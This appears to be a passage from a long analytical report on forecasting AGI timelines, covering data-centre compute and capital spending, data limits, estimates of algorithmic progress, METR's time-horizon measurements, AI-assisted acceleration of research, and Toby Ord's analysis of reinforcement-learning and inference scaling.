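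The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects growth to pause now until the second half of 2027, with no site well ahead of Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion would then reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. In six months at 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and Hyperion could complete one of 4.7 × 10²⁸. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers are training well below what their hardware allows.

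Capital spending has grown as fast as the hardware, though not all of it goes to AI equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Chang (2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*) puts this at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. With a fifth company, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). TrendForce counts nine companies, including four Chinese ones, and forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (cited in Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

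In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around $200 billion. The four American companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but no single laboratory has a budget that large. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and that has to cover research and serving customers as well as training.

Patel's Believer had argued that developers could scale up GPT-4 another 10,000-fold, to the same 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, before the cost reached 1% of world output. AI investment has now almost reached 1% of world output, while the largest known training run used only 25 times GPT-4's compute. These figures are compatible because the investment covers everything the industry does, while Believer was pricing one model. A developer therefore can't count on the whole 1% for training.

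There are also signs of strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to pay for further growth from savings, borrowing or new revenue. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

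### Repeated and synthetic data

Datasets kept growing after 2024, the year Patel's Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, more than twice the 2024 record.

The same post argues that mixture-of-experts models will use up text much faster than the 20-token rule implies. It cites experiments from January 2025 in which a model that used an eighth of its parameters for each token needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that used a 32nd needed six times as many. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter worked best for a dense model trained on Meta's data, so the post suggests six times that, or 240, for the sparsest designs.

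Developers can stretch their text by training on it more than once. The post cites a 2023 paper in which five passes over a dataset worked nearly as well as five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Suppose a fifth of the web's 500 trillion tokens is good enough to use, roughly the share in Epoch AI's study. The 6ND rule then gives these limits:

| Passes over 100 trillion tokens | Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter | Sparse model, 240 per active parameter |
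|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 15 | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Training a sparse model on even 15 passes over the available text would use less than the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that power and chips would allow. Text could therefore become the tightest limit, at least for models trained mostly on text. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that sparse designs might lower the data limit tenfold or more, but left this out of its estimate because researchers poorly understood how such models scale.

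Rereading may also work less well than assumed in the table, because the 2023 experiments used datasets of under a trillion tokens. One commenter on the post suspected that a very large dataset already repeats itself, perhaps with twenty explanations of the same equation in different words, so a second pass would add little. A reply cited a test in which training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on the whole. That supports repeating good text rather than adding bad text, but it doesn't show how many times a model can usefully reread a dataset of 100 trillion tokens.

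The alternative is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from. Skeptic objects that a program learning Go can check whether it has won, but original reasoning has no such test, and that searching through possible thoughts would take an enormous amount of compute. Believer answers that a model only has to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts can learn from that success until it succeeds 10 times in 100, and then 90.

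Epoch AI estimated how much compute synthetic data would take. In its example, a model with N parameters writes the training text for a successor with ten times its training compute, and so about 3.2 times its parameters. Writing normally takes 2N FLOP per token. Reasoning step by step takes ten times as much, but raises the quality of the text to about the successor's level. Each token then takes 20N FLOP to write and 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N, to train on. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute needed, which is a small increase when the gaps run to several orders of magnitude.

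The study still excluded synthetic data from its range, because nobody had shown that it works in pretraining at the largest scale. Extra reasoning usually stops improving the output after one or two orders of magnitude, and a model trained too heavily on machine-written text may get worse. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, where the reasoning models described earlier have advanced most. It is less clear that it could supply the training data needed for the 10³⁵ estimate, which requires a model to predict human writing almost perfectly, because machine-written text adds little information about how people write.

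### Slower growth after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that cost will end the present growth in compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, making it about 160 times as powerful, or 3.55-fold growth a year. Better chips provide only 1.4-fold growth a year for the same money, and larger budgets provide the rest. The Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion. On the same trend, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the post calls barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it rules out unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

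Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement remains. The $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest training systems would become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Commenters on the post questioned the 1.4-fold annual growth rate. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold a year. Together these give 1.56-fold annual growth and shorten the 22 years to 17. Another suggested that chip makers might give up most of their profits in a weaker market, but that can happen only once and would save less than three years. A third thought progress would not visibly slow until 2031 or 2032, because researchers need time to make full use of the compute they already have.

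The post's hardware forecast has held up so far. Epoch AI projected that Abilene would reach about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, the low end of what the post expected. The post's assumption about money looks less secure. A $140 billion system would take less than a tenth of what TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend in 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so AI may be achieving the commercial success that the post treated as an exception. But a $770 billion system would still take about half of the nine companies' expected 2027 spending.

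Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 by looking at market shares. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring that to $8 trillion, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed level.

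### Which requirements fit

The table compares the estimates from earlier sections with Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for 2030. The last column gives the year the largest run would reach each requirement if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year from 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

| Estimate | Required FLOP | Multiple of 2 × 10²⁹ | Year with slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 0.05 | Before 2028 |
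| Barak, 10 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.06 | Before 2028 |
| Barak, 100 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 6 | 2037 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10³¹ | 50 | 2044 |
| Epoch AI, lowered for inefficient imitation | 10³² | 500 | 2051 |
| Epoch AI, refitted constants | 2.5 × 10³² | 1,250 | 2053 |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 150,000 | 2068 |
| Epoch AI's original figure, used by Patel | 10³⁵ | 500,000 | 2071 |

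Colossus 2, which already exists, could meet either of the two lowest requirements in about six months. Barak's smaller model needs 200 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, which would take two passes over the 100 trillion high-quality tokens.

Barak's larger model is above the central figure for 2030 but within the upper part of the ranges for power and chips. It would also need 2,000 trillion tokens, four times the text on the web. Cotra's short-horizon anchor is above the ranges for power and chips but within those for data and latency. Epoch AI's lowered figure of 10³² is at the upper edge of the latency range. All estimates of 2.5 × 10³² or more, including Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and Patel's 10³⁵, exceed all four limits.

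If growth stayed at fivefold a year after a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, developers would reach 10³² FLOP around 2034 instead of 2051. Whether investment can keep rising therefore changes that date by about 17 years. All these dates count only physical compute, and better algorithms would bring them forward.

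## Counting growth in effective compute

The estimates so far all need a figure for the compute that AGI requires, and nobody has found a way to check one. Another method instead compares two models whose abilities are well known. Forecasters work out how much effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grew between them, then estimate when the same growth will happen again. This gives a date for another improvement about as large as the last one, but whether that improvement would amount to AGI is a separate judgement.

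### Aschenbrenner's count

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler because it could sometimes string together a few plausible sentences, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student.

Epoch AI estimated that training took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner counted this as growth of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. If algorithms had improved at their long-run trend of half an order of magnitude a year, they would have added another 2 orders of magnitude over the four years between the two models' releases. He estimated 1 to 2, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, before its 2023 release.

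Aschenbrenner used prices as a rough check on how much algorithmic progress had contributed. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at its launch as GPT-3 had. Under compute-optimal training, the number of parameters, and so the cost of running a model, should grow with the square root of effective compute. Because the price had not risen, he inferred that better algorithms had offset the expected increase, and so supplied about half of the orders of magnitude gained between the two models. He called this calculation naive because some savings make a model cheaper to run but not to train.

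| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

His best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is high for these inputs. His trend rates, half an order of magnitude a year each for compute and algorithms, add up to only 4 over four years. With his best guess of 2 from algorithms, reaching 5 requires 3 from compute. He thought 2 from compute very likely, but the third would require a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called only plausible.

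Aschenbrenner left a further kind of progress, "unhobbling", out of the sum. He used the word for changes that let people use abilities a trained model already has, such as letting it reason in writing, giving it tools and letting it read longer documents. On METR's tests, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the released version 20%, and a version with later training and better tools nearly 40%. He thought the gains from unhobbling were roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms.

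He concluded that another step of the same size would take models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of the best experts, and that unhobbling would turn them from chatbots into something like remote workers. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is a stricter standard than Barak's above-average employee.

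The argument is weakest where it converts orders of magnitude into school years. Researchers can estimate the growth in compute, but they have no comparable measure of the gap in ability between a preschooler and a high-school student, or between a high-school student and an expert. Five more orders of magnitude might bring a smaller improvement, or the wrong kind, such as better exam results without better judgement. Aschenbrenner himself warned that a shortage of text could stall progress and that the result might be expert chatbots rather than expert coworkers.

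His case for this decade in particular, which doesn't rely on the school analogy, starts from the claim that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. He expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and much more slowly from the early 2030s, when spending and the number of researchers could no longer rise so quickly. Someone who has no idea which order of magnitude will be enough should therefore give the 2020s more weight than any later decade.

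### His 2027 picture at the end of 2026

Compute has grown roughly as he forecast. Grok 4's training in 2025 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's, a gain of 1.4 orders of magnitude. Colossus 2 could complete a run 700 times the size of GPT-4's in six months, so the hardware for his lower figure exists a year early. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixfold a year, which adds 1.8 to 2.9 orders of magnitude between March 2023 and December 2026. A developer who repeated a run of Grok 4's size in December 2026 would therefore be 3.2 to 4.3 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 in effective compute, already within his range of 3 to 6.

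He was also right about exams. In 2024 the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which specialists score about 80%, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than the specialists before the end of that year. He also complained that GPT-4 could not operate a computer or work on its own for long. Models can now do both, though not reliably.

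The automated researcher does not exist yet. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A researcher who needed help with more than half of such tasks could not run a project alone. Models do even worse when the work calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away, but what models still lack is mostly the kind of ability that his count could not measure.

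### Davidson's gap

A year before Aschenbrenner, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built a more elaborate model of growth in effective compute in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Unlike Aschenbrenner, he specified a required scale. He took 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms as his median requirement for AI that can do almost every cognitive task as well as a professional. He mainly asked how long it would take to get there from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020.

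His best guess was that full AGI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the 20% system, which puts the 20% system at 10³² FLOP. The evidence for this gap was weak, and different lines of evidence gave different sizes. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more increases of that size would cross the gap, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brain sizes suggested about two orders of magnitude. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so one ten times larger might add 120, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude possible.

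To find the speed of crossing, he added three growth rates:

growth in effective compute = growth in algorithms + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in spending

Before allowing for any help from AI, he expected effective compute to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 once the largest runs could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing the gap takes eight years. A simulation that included more of the delays gave twelve years.

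Davidson then let AI do part of the research. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). If AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited, the multiple rises to 1/(1 − x)³, using his best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Automating half the tasks therefore raises output between twofold and eightfold. This feedback cut the crossing from twelve years to five. When he drew the inputs from ranges instead of fixing them, the median crossing took about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median date for AGI was 2043.

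His assumption about algorithmic progress now looks much too low. He followed Cotra in assuming that efficiency would double every 2.5 years, and called this conservative. If algorithmic efficiency triples and physical compute grows fivefold each year, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude annually. Starting from Grok 4's training run, equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, effective compute would reach his 20% level in early 2028 and his AGI level in mid-2031, even without feedback from automation.

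At sixfold algorithmic progress, the same calculation gives mid-2026 and early 2029. The earlier date has passed. Davidson estimated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and current AI revenue is far below that. The comparison is rough because his definition gives firms a year to adapt, but it suggests that his lower threshold is too low or that sixfold progress is too fast for this purpose.

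### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers compare algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is tenfold. Laboratories rarely rerun old methods at full scale, so most estimates come from statistical analysis of published models.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used 230 models, 103 of them transformers and most of the others older recurrent networks. They fitted a scaling law that allows for improvement over time and found a total gain of about 20,000-fold in nine years, or threefold a year. The switch to the transformer accounted for a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total in orders of magnitude. They warned that this share depends on how one evaluates the transformer.

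A later study by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, measured by the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The 2024 study measured the compute needed to reach a given loss, so improvements that raise test scores without lowering the loss can count in the newer estimate but not in the older one.

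The table combines three rates with fivefold yearly growth in physical compute. The last column gives the time needed to gain Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Years to gain five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson's assumption) | 6.6-fold | 6.1 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 15-fold | 4.3 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 30-fold | 3.4 |

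All three rows treat algorithms as a separate source of growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In a small transformer, they swapped modern components for older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold, so multiplying published improvements exaggerates progress.

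They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading recurrent design before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, while the improvements made to transformers since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size tested. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the switch to compute-optimal training a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

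When a new design's advantage grows with scale, a single invention can look like a steady series of them. For example, if the old design's loss falls with an exponent four fifths as large as the new design's, the new design's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.2. If compute rises fivefold a year, the gain measured against the old design rises by 38% a year, even if nobody has discovered anything since the new design appeared and the gain measured against the new design is zero.

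This supports Epoch AI's suggestion that a slowdown in scaling would also slow algorithmic progress. It also means that adding separate growth rates for compute and algorithms counts part of the growth in compute twice. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude less than GPT-4 took.

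### When AI speeds up AI research

A constant growth rate also assumes that researchers keep working at the same pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence against this. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

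The measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

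METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

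METR researcher Thomas Kwa reached a similar figure from code output. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but even if research output rose only with the cube root of code output, it would have doubled. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that a researcher's output had more than doubled. The result depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when machines write most of it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

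METR's finding is hard to express as growth in effective compute. If the benchmark score rises in step with orders of magnitude of effective compute, the old pace was 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, of which 0.70 came from physical compute. Doubling the total pace while physical compute grows as before would require algorithms to improve about 45-fold a year instead of threefold. If the pace instead rose 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, algorithms would have to improve ninefold. The 45-fold rate is hard to believe. More likely, some gains, such as those from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, raise benchmark scores more than effective compute can explain. Epoch AI also found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

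The effect on forecasts depends on whether the acceleration continues. If the gap is five orders of magnitude and the old pace was one per year, the gap closes in 5 years at that pace, or in 2.5 years if the pace has doubled once. If the pace has doubled and then doubles again every year, the gap closes in under 1.5 years, and a gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in 2.2 years. Continuing acceleration would make the required scale matter much less than it does in the earlier estimates.

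A single doubling is far less than the feedback Aschenbrenner predicted, in which automated researchers would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. It is closer to the early stage of Davidson's model, where AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest. Diminishing returns could also reduce the gain. In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative research effort on algorithms yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain the pace.

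### METR's time horizons

Some forecasters avoid having to convert compute into ability by extrapolating a measure of ability directly. The most widely used is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it to explain why models that knew so much still could not reliably do fairly simple computer-based work, such as a remote assistant's. METR suspected that the models had the skill for each step but had trouble stringing many steps together.

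METR gives people with the right expertise a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. h doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

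GPT-5's horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 26 minutes at 80% imply that k is about 0.83. With that value, the 99% horizon is 250 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about half a minute for GPT-5. That is eight doublings below the 50% horizon, compared with 2.4 for the 80% horizon. This estimate is rough because a few faulty tasks can have a large effect on the curve at such high success rates.

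In the original study, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing 3.3-fold a year. METR revised the study in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. It found that the horizon doubled about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, growing eightfold a year. Newsroom America also gives four months in its November report.

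AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the study's authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 14.5 hours in February 2026. This threefold rise may partly reflect the limits of the test. To locate the horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Once a model can do most of the tasks, the result depends on a few long ones, and one more success or failure can change it by many hours.

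The full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Testing people on such tasks is expensive, so the longest task lengths are partly estimates, and the scale is less certain in the range that the best models have now reached.

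### A month-long task under two doubling times

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 11.5 times Opus 4.6's horizon, or 3.5 doublings. Counting from February 2026, and assuming that the gaps between reliability levels stay as they were for GPT-5, the best models would complete such tasks at these dates:

| Reliability on a month-long task | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
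|---|---|---|
| 50% | April 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80% | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 99% | End of 2029 | Late 2032 |

The required reliability matters more here than the doubling time. Raising it from 50% to 99% adds between two and a half and nearly five years, while the slower doubling time adds less than one year at 50% and almost three at 99%. An employer might accept 50% reliability if the work is easy to check, but would otherwise need much more.

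The dates also assume that real work is like METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's reports on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would delay every date in the table by 20 months at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one.

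OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of just under three hours in October 2026. Going from three hours to a month takes 5.8 doublings. Models would then succeed at month-long tasks half the time in September 2028 at the faster rate or early 2030 at the slower one.

### Whether the scale has real units

The extrapolation treats each doubling as an equal step. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks is the same improvement as going from one-week to two-week tasks. A curve that looks exponential on METR's chart could look straight, or flatten out, on another reasonable scale.

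The choice of tasks also affects the curve. A job may take a person eight hours because it has sixteen routine steps or because it needs one difficult idea. If the long tasks in the set are mostly routine, the horizon will rise quickly once models learn to keep track of their progress through the steps. The same models could show much slower growth on a set with more tasks that need difficult ideas. METR also prefers tasks it can score automatically, and developers train their models heavily on that kind of work.

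foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of the study's authors has defended its central findings against criticism of the method. There is a good case for the measure. Human working time strongly predicts which tasks a model will complete, and an hour of work means something outside the test, unlike a point on a benchmark. Someone who wants to know when AI will do month-long projects doesn't need equal units of intelligence, only a reliable relation between task length and success. Large errors in the level also do limited damage. If every horizon were ten times too long, the dates would slip by 3.3 doublings, or between 13 and 23 months.

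That defence works only if the error stays the same size. If the gap between test tasks and real work widens as tasks get longer, the doubling time itself is wrong, and the forecast gets less accurate the further it extends. Naam finds that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's results on tasks of two to four hours are more favourable to METR's trend. The agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If k is the same for this work as for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, that rise equals 1.8 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. But k may well differ for research inside a company, and seven months is a short period to infer a trend from.

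## Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning and thinking time

Most of the estimates so far count training compute, and until 2024 nearly all of that went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning and inference instead. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often ones a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running the finished model, and it now uses more compute because models trained this way do better when they reason at length before answering.

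OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first such model, and reported its results on AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, which lacked this training, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when it took a consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. Two charts in the announcement showed o1's accuracy rising steadily, one as more compute was used for reinforcement learning and the other as more was used for thinking.

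### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used these charts to compare the two kinds of compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that both were logarithmic and covered almost exactly two orders of magnitude. Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

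Each order of magnitude more compute therefore raised scores by 30 percentage points when used for thinking and by 16.5 when used for reinforcement learning. At the reinforcement learning rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord rounded that rate to half the thinking rate, or 15 points, which gives four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times. A later OpenAI chart supports the rounding. It shows scores on another version of AIME rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 7,400 times the compute.

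If reinforcement learning must be scaled up by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time for the same improvement, then ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as tripling thinking time. Ord found that pattern between o1 and its successor o3, which had about ten times the reinforcement learning. He also found it between o3 and GPT-5, but that comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

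One plausible reason for the shallow slope is that reinforcement learning provides much less information per token than pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, or about 30,000 bits from 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a mathematics problem might take 10,000 tokens and be marked only right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. That bit may be more useful than one from pretraining, though, because it concerns whether the reasoning worked rather than which word came next.

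### The price of a GPT-sized step

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cited two estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in thinking. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, he arrived at a rough equivalence for one GPT-sized step:

100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × thinking ≈ 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning

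At first, developers could still scale up reinforcement learning a lot while adding little to total training compute, because they started from so little. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%.

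Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into reinforcement learning, a million times as much would be 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, which is 1,250 times the largest run that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030. Ord thought one more tenfold increase was possible and would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

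Thinking avoids the large training bill, but the customer or the developer pays for it at every use. With a thousandfold increase, a 10-cent answer would cost $100. Which option is cheaper depends on how heavily people use the model. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on training, half of it on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would add a one-time cost of $4.5 billion. Three times as much thinking would give the same gain but add twice the original running cost. The extra training is therefore cheaper if the model's lifetime running cost would otherwise exceed $2.25 billion. For the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, the threshold is $22.5 billion.

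### How much the charts can support

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slopes come from a few points on charts with unnumbered axes and depend on details outsiders can't see. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI cites the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which a better training method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at a much smaller scale.

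If the slope for reinforcement learning were twice as steep, matching the slope for thinking, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million times as much. The million-fold figure is therefore a poor basis for ruling out progress, although even a thousandfold increase would be expensive.

The straight lines can't continue either, because no score exceeds 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

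score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If the score starts at zero and the ceiling is 100%, going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/B) times the compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a B of about 0.3. Going from 80% to 95% would then take another 180 times the compute, whereas his straight line implies 10 times.

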